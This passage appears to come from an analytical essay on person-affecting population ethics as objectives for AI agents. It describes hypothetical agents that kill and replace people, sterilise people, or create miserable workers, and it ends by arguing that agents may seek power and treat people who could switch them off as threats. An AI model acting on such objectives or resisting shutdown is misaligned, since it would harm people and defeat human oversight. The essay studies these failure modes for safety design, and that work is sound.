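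(W_A − W_B) + (C_A × n_B / n_A − C_B) + min(0, C_A × (1 − n_B / n_A)).

W is the expected total welfare of people who exist under both options, C is the expected total welfare of contingent people, and n is the expected number of contingent people. This version of the formula divides contingent welfare in proportion to the number of people. The last term covers A's extra people, whose welfare counts only if their lives are bad.

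Suppose ten existing people each have a welfare of 50. There is an 80 per cent chance that they will have 100 successors, each also at 50, and a 20 per cent chance that they will have none. Nobody would die early in either case. A precaution would lower each existing person's welfare by one point and change which successors are born.

| Effect of the precaution | Change for existing people | Change counted for successors | Agent's choice |
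|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the chance of having successors to 90% | −10 | 0 | Refuse |
| Raises the successors' welfare from 50 to 51 | −10 | +80 | Accept |
| Removes an additional 10% chance of 100 successors at −50 | −10 | +889 | Accept |
| Adds a 10% chance of 100 successors at 20 | −10 | −267 | Refuse |

The first row means that the agent won't sacrifice anything merely to make extinction less likely. On a soft view, it could either make or refuse such a sacrifice. The second and third rows match Thomas's conclusion that many views still require sacrifices to improve future lives, and that reducing the number and severity of bad lives has especially wide support.

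The last row is more troubling. The added successors would have good lives, but they would lower the average for contingent people from 50 to about 47, which is a loss on the wide view. The agent would therefore refuse the precaution even if it were free, and would prefer extinction exactly when survival would bring good but less happy lives.

#### Why Dasgupta's rule is harder to extend

Thomas's principles apply directly to a choice between two options. The first step of Dasgupta's rule can eliminate an outcome only by comparing it with another that has the same number of people. Two policies almost never lead to the same number of people in every state of the world. If the first step requires equal numbers in every state, it eliminates nothing, and the rule becomes necessitarianism.

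The designer could apply the first step separately in each state. Suppose two policies both produce 100 successors. If a coin lands heads, each successor has a welfare of 50 under the first policy and 49 under the second. If it lands tails, each has 10 under the first and 60 under the second. The step eliminates the second policy on heads and the first on tails, leaving none. It also ignores that the second policy is only one point per person worse on heads but 50 points better on tails.

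Comparing expected numbers would avoid this, but a tiny difference in the chance of one extra birth would make the expected numbers unequal. The more robust version of the first step, which uses both the total and average views, works without equal numbers but needs a rule for averages under risk. Two such rules, the expected average and Thomas's ratio, can rank options differently. The second step, which counts only necessary people, has a similar problem, because someone may exist under every option if the coin lands heads but not if it lands tails.

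### Vast numbers of people who already count

An objective that counts only necessary people, those who will exist whatever the agent does, might still give the agent reason to consider the far future. Carl Shulman argues that such an objective isn't confined to the near term, even though the agent's actions change who is born, because there may be astronomically many necessary people, or necessary people with astronomically long lives. Even if these possibilities are unlikely, they could account for most of the agent's expected effect on necessary people.

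One of his examples is life extension. If existing people live long enough to use the resources of other stars, how civilisation develops over the very long run affects them directly. They might also run on computers and experience many subjective years for each calendar year.

How far into the future the agent would plan for today's people depends on how long technology can keep them alive. At Bostrom's constant death rate of 1 in 1,400 a year, about 6 million of today's 8 billion people would still be alive after 10,000 years, and the last would probably die after roughly 30,000. Mind uploading with backups could extend lives much further. But the agent would care about those later times for the sake of people alive today, so longer lives don't give it a reason to protect people born later.

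Shulman's second example is aliens. Our actions can't affect distant civilisations faster than light can travel, so anyone born there before our influence arrives will exist whatever we do. Our influence will then start to change who is born, but those already alive will still be necessary people. Our descendants could help or harm those who live long enough. A necessitarian agent might therefore want humanity to survive and develop to benefit aliens, even though it gave our descendants' welfare no weight in itself.

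A new power over births could remove an isolated community on Earth from the set of beings the agent counts, but it couldn't remove these aliens, because no power lets the agent reach them sooner. A presentist agent, however, would count only those already alive. The argument also depends on whether such aliens exist, live long and lie within our eventual reach. Shulman acknowledges these uncertainties, and he thinks the stakes are still lower than on views that also count contingent people.

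His third example is fission. If every successor counts as the original person, repeated copying could fill the far future with people who count. But a designer who has blocked the incentive to copy people can't also rely on that incentive to protect the future.

### Wilkinson's impossibility results

Wilkinson gives a more general argument that doesn't require any existing person to live that long. He defends a form of longtermism, the view that in some of our most important decisions, the best option is whichever is best for the long-term future. He asks whether someone can reject this view on moral grounds alone, even if the future is huge and we have promising ways to improve it. To favor his opponents as much as he can, he assumes that we can always benefit everyone alive for certain, that we have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of improving the distant future, and that doing so changes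 everyone's identity.

Wilkinson's argument begins with a case that involves no risk. The following three outcomes, adapted from his, pose a problem for the view that better lives for different future people can never outweigh a sacrifice by present people.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cora | Dan | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 50 | – | – | 100 | 100 | – |
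| 3 | – | 100 | – | 50 | – | 50 |

Ann is the only person in both of the first two outcomes, and she is better off in outcome 1. On a strict narrow view, outcome 1 is therefore better, even though outcome 2 has more total welfare. By the same reasoning, outcome 2 is better than outcome 3 because of Dan, and outcome 3 is better than outcome 1 because of Ben, so the preferences form a cycle. A necessitarian agent choosing among all three avoids the cycle only because it scores every outcome at zero, since nobody exists in all of them.

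A more cautious opponent could claim only that outcome 2 isn't better than outcome 1. If the time at which people live doesn't affect how good an outcome is, similar reasoning implies that outcome 3 isn't better than outcome 2 and outcome 1 isn't better than outcome 3. If outcomes with equally many people are always comparable and "at least as good as" is transitive, all three must be equally good. But if Cora is then raised from 50 to 100 in outcome 1, the improved outcome is better than the original, so it must also be better than outcome 3. Ben, the only person in both, is worse off in the improved outcome, so this is the kind of verdict the opponent wanted to reject.

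The opponent has to reject transitivity, the comparability of outcomes with equally many people, or the principle that one outcome is better than another if the same people exist in both and some are better off while nobody is worse off. Narrow views that produce cycles already violate transitivity. An objective with a neutral range avoids this problem because it ranks equally large populations by total welfare.

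To bring in risk, Wilkinson compares a future in which particular people are sure to have great lives with a gamble for the same people. Suppose an okay life has a welfare of 50 and a great life has 100. The gamble gives each person a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fantastic life and otherwise an okay one. It has higher expected welfare for every future person if a fantastic life has a welfare above 50,050. If what is better in expectation for each person is better overall, the gamble is better than the guaranteed great lives. And if the future with guaranteed great lives was already better than one that favours present people, the gamble is also better than the one that favours present people.

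An opponent could say that no life can be that good, or that enormous gains don't make up for small probabilities. Wilkinson objects that the second answer implies that, at some probability, no improvement in the prize, however great, would justify even a tiny reduction in the chance of winning it.

The results concern which prospects are better, not what anyone is obliged to do. Someone who treats the person-affecting restriction as a theory of permissible choice, as Thomas does, can accept these results without accepting a duty to sacrifice the interests of present people.

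Wilkinson extends the argument to futures that are both better and more populous by adding a principle about extremely happy people. If one outcome is better than another, adding such a person to the better outcome leaves it at least as good as the other. He concludes that the value of reducing extinction risk is also hard to dismiss. But the worse outcome in these comparisons still contains some future people, so the argument shows that a better future can remain better when it is also larger, but not that a future with people is better than one with nobody.

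One of Wilkinson's principles, that an outcome is better if it has a higher total, a higher average and less inequality, does cover some cases of extinction. If present people are unequal, and an enormous future population would be better off than they are and equally happy with one another, the principle ranks survival above extinction. But the principle already conflicts with some person-affecting views, and Wilkinson admits that rejecting it may not be a serious drawback.

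### Defending neutrality about extinction

Defenders of strict neutrality can accept a duty to improve future lives but deny that we must ensure future people exist. Thomas explains that the usual motivation for this view is that someone who never exists has no complaint. By this reasoning, a peaceful end to humanity would not harm the people who could have lived afterwards, however many that is.

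Defenders can also say that humanity's survival matters for reasons unrelated to the welfare of future people. Thomas notes that such reasons might mean we ought to choose the Good Future over the Extinct Future, but not if that meant sacrificing anything like as much as the total view requires. The size of that sacrifice is the defenders' best argument, because giving up everything that makes eight billion lives worthwhile for a one-in-a-billion improvement in the odds seems at least as hard to accept as indifference to a painless extinction.

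Neutrality doesn't have to make extinction desirable, even though any long future will probably include some miserable people. Thomas borrows a distinction from Joshua Gert between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. Good future lives might justify accepting the risk of some bad ones without requiring anyone to create either.

This answer is coherent, but it permits humanity either to continue or to stop. In the no successors test, a strict objective goes further and requires the agent to let humanity end, because each existing person gains one point. The hard version of Thomas's view also requires this, while the soft version permits the agent to keep the successors. A designer who believes extinction is neutral therefore has good reason to prefer the soft version, or to leave the choice to the people who would each give up a point if humanity continued.

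## Adding other terms to the objective

A strict objective gives good new lives no weight, so it allows humanity to end in exchange for a gain of one point per person. A designer who finds that hard to accept could keep the restriction as one part of the objective and add another, such as a small weight for new lives or a rule against killing, rather than return to the total view.

### A small weight for good new lives

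Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, imagines that a colony of flourishing people will come into existence in a distant, otherwise unreachable realm unless you eat a particular apple. Chappell thinks eating it would be wrong. An agent with V₁ or V₂ would eat it for any benefit, however small. Chappell holds that possible people matter, but that people are free to stay childless because pregnancy and child-rearing demand so much of them. That explanation gives an AI little excuse for not creating new minds when it can do so without burdening anyone's body or plans.

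Chappell still thinks existing people come first. If you could give Ann several better decades, or create Ben with the same amount of welfare, you should help Ann. One explanation is that people who will exist whatever we decide deserve extra weight. But if we discount a miserable child's suffering and let him be born, he becomes actual and we regret the discount, as we could have predicted. Chappell therefore suggests discounting only a possible person's interest in existing, and giving full weight to the interest in not existing. As an objective, this becomes

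V_k(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) over necessary people + Σ [k max(0, wⱼ(x)) + min(0, wⱼ(x))] over contingent people who live in x,

where k is a weight between 0 and 1.

| Test | Score of A | Score of B | The agent chooses A if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Costly creation | 500 | 400 + 1,000k | k is below 0.1 |
| 2. Replacement | 500 | 200 + 800k | k is below 0.375 |
| 3. Miserable workers | 500 | 10 | k has any value |
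| 4. Depletion | 500 + 500k | 510 + 200k | k is above 0.033 |
| 5. No successors | 500 + 500k | 510 | k is above 0.02 |

The weights that pass all five tests range from about a thirtieth to a tenth, as with the moderate position. Giving bad lives full weight doesn't restore V₁'s aversion to mixed populations. With k at 0.05, the generation with nine people at 60 and one at −10 adds 17 points, whereas under V₁ it subtracted 10.

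Chappell's paper doesn't give a figure. In a later online discussion, he said he would be most comfortable around 0.5 but could be persuaded of anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Even 0.2 is too high to stop the agent from creating beings when doing so makes existing people worse off. At 0.5 the agent also kills and replaces people, because replacing them scores 600 and leaving them alive scores 500.

The more serious problem is still that enough newcomers can overcome any fixed weight. With n newcomers, the agent refuses costly creation only if k is below 10/n. If costly creation produced 10,000 newcomers instead of 100, k would have to be below 0.001, and the agent would then use up the resources in test 4 and let the population end in test 5. Even 300 newcomers are enough to leave no weight that passes every test. Eckersley similarly argues that a fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare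 can look sensible for today's population but fail once technology allows a much larger one.

### A cap on what new lives can add

The designer needs to put an upper bound on how much the newcomers' welfare can add to the objective, because making its weight shrink as their numbers grow isn't enough. If the agent counted the square root of the newcomers' total welfare, 10,000 of them at welfare 10 would still add 316 points, more than the 100 that existing people lose. Eckersley notes that any unbounded increasing function of total welfare eventually leads to the repugnant conclusion.

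Suppose k is 0.05 and good new lives can add at most 50 points in total. The agent then passes the five tests, and costly creation scores at most 450 however many newcomers there are. But the successors reach the cap once their combined welfare is 1,000 points, which takes only 20 people with 50 points each. If the depletion test ran for 1,000 generations, conserving and depleting would both add the full 50 points, and the agent would deplete because that gives existing people ten more points.

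The cap also restores the incentive to destroy the world. In the earlier case with 950 happy descendants and 50 miserable ones, the good lives now add only 50 points while the bad ones subtract 500, so letting everyone live scores 50 and killing the ten existing people scores 200. Capping the bad lives as well would fix this case but remove the protection against creating miserable workers. If bad lives could never subtract more than 50 points in total, the agent would create a million miserable workers to give each existing person an extra six points.

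The effect of the allowance also depends on whether it resets with each choice. If it does, the agent can take 49 points from the original ten people to create a hundred newcomers, then do it again, because newcomers count in full once they exist. After ten rounds, the original people have 10 points left between them. An agent that keeps a running total avoids this, but once it has used up the allowance, it gives no weight to the good life of anyone born later.

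### A critical level for new lives

The designer could subtract a fixed critical level, c, from the value of each new life instead of shrinking that value. This level works like Broome's single neutral level. The agent rejects the miserable workers and the depletion if c is zero or higher, and it refuses costly creation if c is above 9.

No single level c works for both replacement and no successors. By the same sums as for the neutral range, c has to be at least 50 to remove the incentive to replace people, and at exactly 50 the options only tie. But c has to be below 49 for the agent to keep the successors. If the replacements had a welfare of 70, any level between 40 and 49 would work, but an agent that can make happier people has no reason to stop at 70.

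Combining the two devices works better. Suppose c is 25, each good new life adds half of w − 25, and bad lives still count in full, minus the same 12.5 points. The agent now gives the hoped-for answer in all five tests. In costly creation, each newcomer at 10 lowers the score, so adding more of them strengthens the refusal. But the incentive reappears when the new lives are better. A newcomer at 30 adds 2.5 points, so 41 of them justify taking 100 points from existing people, and ten replacements at 86 justify the killing.

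Critical levels also lead to the sadistic conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proposes a very weak condition to rule out the worst cases: for some number of lives at some level of suffering, adding them should never be better than adding good lives, however many good lives are added. No positive critical level meets this condition. With c at 30, adding a million people at −1,000 scores better than adding 52 million people at 10.

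The best argument for a fixed level is, roughly, that how well dead people's lives went shouldn't affect a choice that can't change those lives. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) call this axiom independence of the utilities of the dead, and derive critical-level principles from it in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*. In their framework, the axiom also implies that later people can't count for less just because they live later.

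A designer who replaces the single critical level with a range, as in the repair that makes some outcomes incomparable, still can't single out the troublesome cases. *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga) shows that under some plausible conditions the critical levels must form an interval. An objective that is neutral about newcomers at welfare levels 10 and 80 must then also be neutral about successors at 50.

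### A separate rule against killing

The critical level has to reach 50 only because of the replacement test. If a separate rule forbids the agent from killing, any level between 9 and 49 passes the other four tests. The agent would first rule out every option in which it kills someone, then compare the scores of the remaining options. The rule would also prevent the killing that wide views permit when successors gain enough from it.

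Such a rule fits ordinary attitudes. Chappell quotes the philosopher Christian Piller's summary that "destruction is forbidden; creation is not obligatory". The rule has to limit the agent's own actions rather than give it a number of killings to minimise, because an empty world contains no killings. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, give related examples of goals that go wrong, including an AI that tries to make all people flourish by secretly killing people until the few who remain are all flourishing.

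A penalty for each death would be more flexible than a ban. On the total view, a penalty of more than 50 points would stop the agent in the replacement test. But if the penalty applied to every early death, creating someone with a short, happy life and a welfare of 40 would count as a loss. Chappell has argued that death may be bad in itself because it thwarts people's plans, but that a short, happy life is still worth having. The designer could avoid this problem by penalising only killings by the agent, but creating enough new people would still outweigh the penalty.

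A ban doesn't have that weakness, but it leaves a good deal open:

- **Preventing births.** The agent can still sterilise people so that it won't have to share with their children. Chappell points out that the reason not to sterilise people against their will comes from respect for the would-be parents, so it needs a rule of its own.
- **Creating beings as tools.** Nothing in the ban prevents the agent from creating workers at welfare 1 to serve existing people. It can't kill them afterwards, but it might pause digital workers indefinitely.
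- **Letting people die.** An agent that withholds food or medicine can reach the same result as in the replacement test. If the ban covers these deaths too, preventing them takes priority over everything else the agent could do.
- **Risk.** Almost any large action might kill someone. If the rule permits a one-in-a-million risk to each person, an action that affects 8 billion people can be expected to kill 8,000.

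The ban is still worth including despite these gaps, but it needs a careful definition. It is the only addition discussed so far that protects existing people no matter how many others the agent could create or how happy it could make them.

### Giving more weight to the worst off

Stuart Armstrong has described an objective that builds a small asymmetry between killing and not creating into the sum itself. The agent lists everyone who ever lives from worst off to best off, then calculates

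R(x) = Σ γ^(i−1) uᵢ(x),

where u₁ is the lowest lifetime welfare, u₂ the next lowest, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the worst-off person has a weight of 1, the next 0.9 and the third 0.81. As γ approaches 1, the formula approaches the total view.

| Test | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Costly creation | 326 | 100 |
| 2. Replacement | 326 | 312 |
| 3. Miserable workers | 326 | −50 |
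| 4. Depletion | 439 | 246 |
| 5. No successors | 439 | 332 |

The agent chooses option A every time, without knowing who is necessary or matching people with each other. But existing people have no special status, so they have little protection. The agent would lower them from 50 to 40 to create just six newcomers at 40, and it would kill them if there were twelve replacements at 80 instead of ten.

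Under the formula, whether creating someone raises the score also depends on people who lived in the distant past, which violates independence of the utilities of the dead. If only the ten people at 50 have ever lived, creating someone at 40 raises the score from 326 to 333. If a hundred people at 50 also lived in ancient Egypt, creating the same person lowers the score from 500 to 490. Armstrong presents the formula as an example and says he would want a greater asymmetry between life and death.

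In another online discussion, he considered counting only the preferences of beings who exist or will exist. Killing someone who wants to live would then count as a loss, even if a happier person took her place. But Armstrong pointed out that this rewards the agent for creating beings who are very easy to satisfy and don't mind dying. He added that total and average utilitarianism have a similar fault, since both favour creating whatever scores highest.

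The commenter he was talking to suggested borrowing Parfit's idea of counting only preferences about one's own life. This would stop the agent from creating beings whose only wish is that the speed of light stay constant. It wouldn't stop the agent from creating beings with very modest ambitions for themselves, and the commenter was willing to handle that case by simply decreeing that varied, human-like minds are better. A ban on killing doesn't help either, because the agent could create such beings and let them die.

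### Why no formula satisfies everyone

Each of these additions repairs one verdict and damages another. Greaves argues that the impossibility theorems show this is no coincidence. Eckersley presents one of the simplest, from Arrhenius, which proves that no complete ranking can meet four conditions:

- Quality: some equal population of very happy people is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living.
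- Inequality Aversion: for any better-off group, there is a larger worse-off group such that bringing everyone to a given level in between is at least as good as leaving both groups as they are.
- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- Dominance Addition: making people better off while adding others with good lives doesn't make the outcome worse.

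Huemer's three outcomes show how these conditions conflict. Let A be the population that Quality protects. By Dominance Addition, A+ is at least as good as A. Sharing the welfare in A+ equally would give everyone 2, and by Inequality Aversion this is at least as good as A+. (If the added group is too small for that condition to apply, we can choose a larger one.) Z gives everyone 3, so by Egalitarian Dominance it is better than the equal distribution. Z is therefore better than A, which contradicts Quality.

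If the original million already exist, the objectives in this table give up different parts of the argument.

| Objective | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Presentism and necessitarianism | Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance |
| A wide, hard view applied to two outcomes at a time | Transitivity |
| A reduced weight for good new lives | Quality |
| A cap on the value of new lives | Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance |
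| A positive critical level | Dominance Addition |
| Armstrong's rank-discounted sum | Dominance Addition |

Giving up Inequality Aversion seems reasonable for someone who wants to protect existing people, since the condition requires those people to fall from 101 to 2. Presentism violates Egalitarian Dominance, because it ranks two populations of future people as equal even when everyone in one is happier. That is much harder to defend. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, Arrhenius (1999) calls Egalitarian Dominance "as uncontroversial as it gets in population axiology".

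A designer also can't dismiss the theorems for overlooking person-affecting views. A longer study by Arrhenius also considers theories that count welfare differently depending on when people live or whether they exist in other outcomes, and proves that no theory meets all of the study's conditions. Giving up transitivity doesn't help much either. Arrhenius reports that the theorems can be rebuilt as claims about what one ought to choose, which leads to a moral dilemma in which every available action is forbidden. This weakens the reply that the restriction is only a theory of permissible choice.

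One way to avoid Arrhenius's impossibility theorems is to deny their assumption that a finite series of small steps connects any two levels of welfare. Without that assumption, a view on which some differences in welfare outweigh any number of smaller ones can meet every condition in the theorems. But Thornley argues in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of finite fine-grainedness)* that the impossibility returns when the agent has to rank risky prospects.

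Aliman and Kester reject the theorems' starting point. They think a ranking should depend on the mental states of the people making it and reflect the whole change from one situation to another, not only its outcome. People in a world like A may find a move to Z repugnant, while people in a world like Z may find a move to A repugnant because it could involve a genocide. Aliman and Kester's approach would count heavily against killing and replacement. But the standard shifts whenever the evaluators change, and they expect society to keep updating it, so the problems of a changing counted set return. Future people also get only as much weight as the present evaluators are inclined to give them.

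### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

Eckersley concludes that powerful AI systems, and other systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, shouldn't have a complete ranking of outcomes. They could use a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, or assign a probability that one outcome is better than another. In Huemer's case, a partial ranking could leave A unranked against both A+ and Z. With probabilities, at least one condition in a cycle of n has a 1/n or greater chance of being violated, which is at least 25 per cent for the four conditions above.

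Partial rankings don't satisfy the theorems' conditions. Arrhenius had already allowed for populations that can't be compared, and the contradiction remained. Eckersley's approach fails more mildly, because the agent gives no verdict where a condition requires one. But incomparability can have implausible implications of its own. Arrhenius and Stefansson examine a proposal by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz that uses it to block an argument for the repugnant conclusion. They argue that the proposal can block a stronger version of the argument only by giving inequality implausible weight, so that a population may be no worse than another of the same size in which everyone is better off.

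The agent still needs a rule for acting on these probabilities. Averaging the scores gives it a complete ranking again. An agent that gives presentism 90 per cent and the total view 10 per cent scores outcomes as if new people had a weight of 0.1, and 101 newcomers are enough to make it accept creation that leaves existing people worse off. Eckersley suggests drawing at random from the actions that are sufficiently likely to be best, but if killing and replacing people passed that threshold, repeated draws would sooner or later select it. Under his other, safer suggestion, the agent acts only if one option is more likely to be best than the next by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision.

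Eckersley also hopes that uncertainty will make agents less domineering. He conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless those others are likely to threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either claim, and the second looks doubtful. Energy, computing power and freedom from interference are useful under the total view, a critical-level view or presentism, so an agent can pursue them without settling which view is right. And people who might switch the agent off threaten nearly every objective it could have, so the exception may apply to the people the uncertainty was meant to protect.
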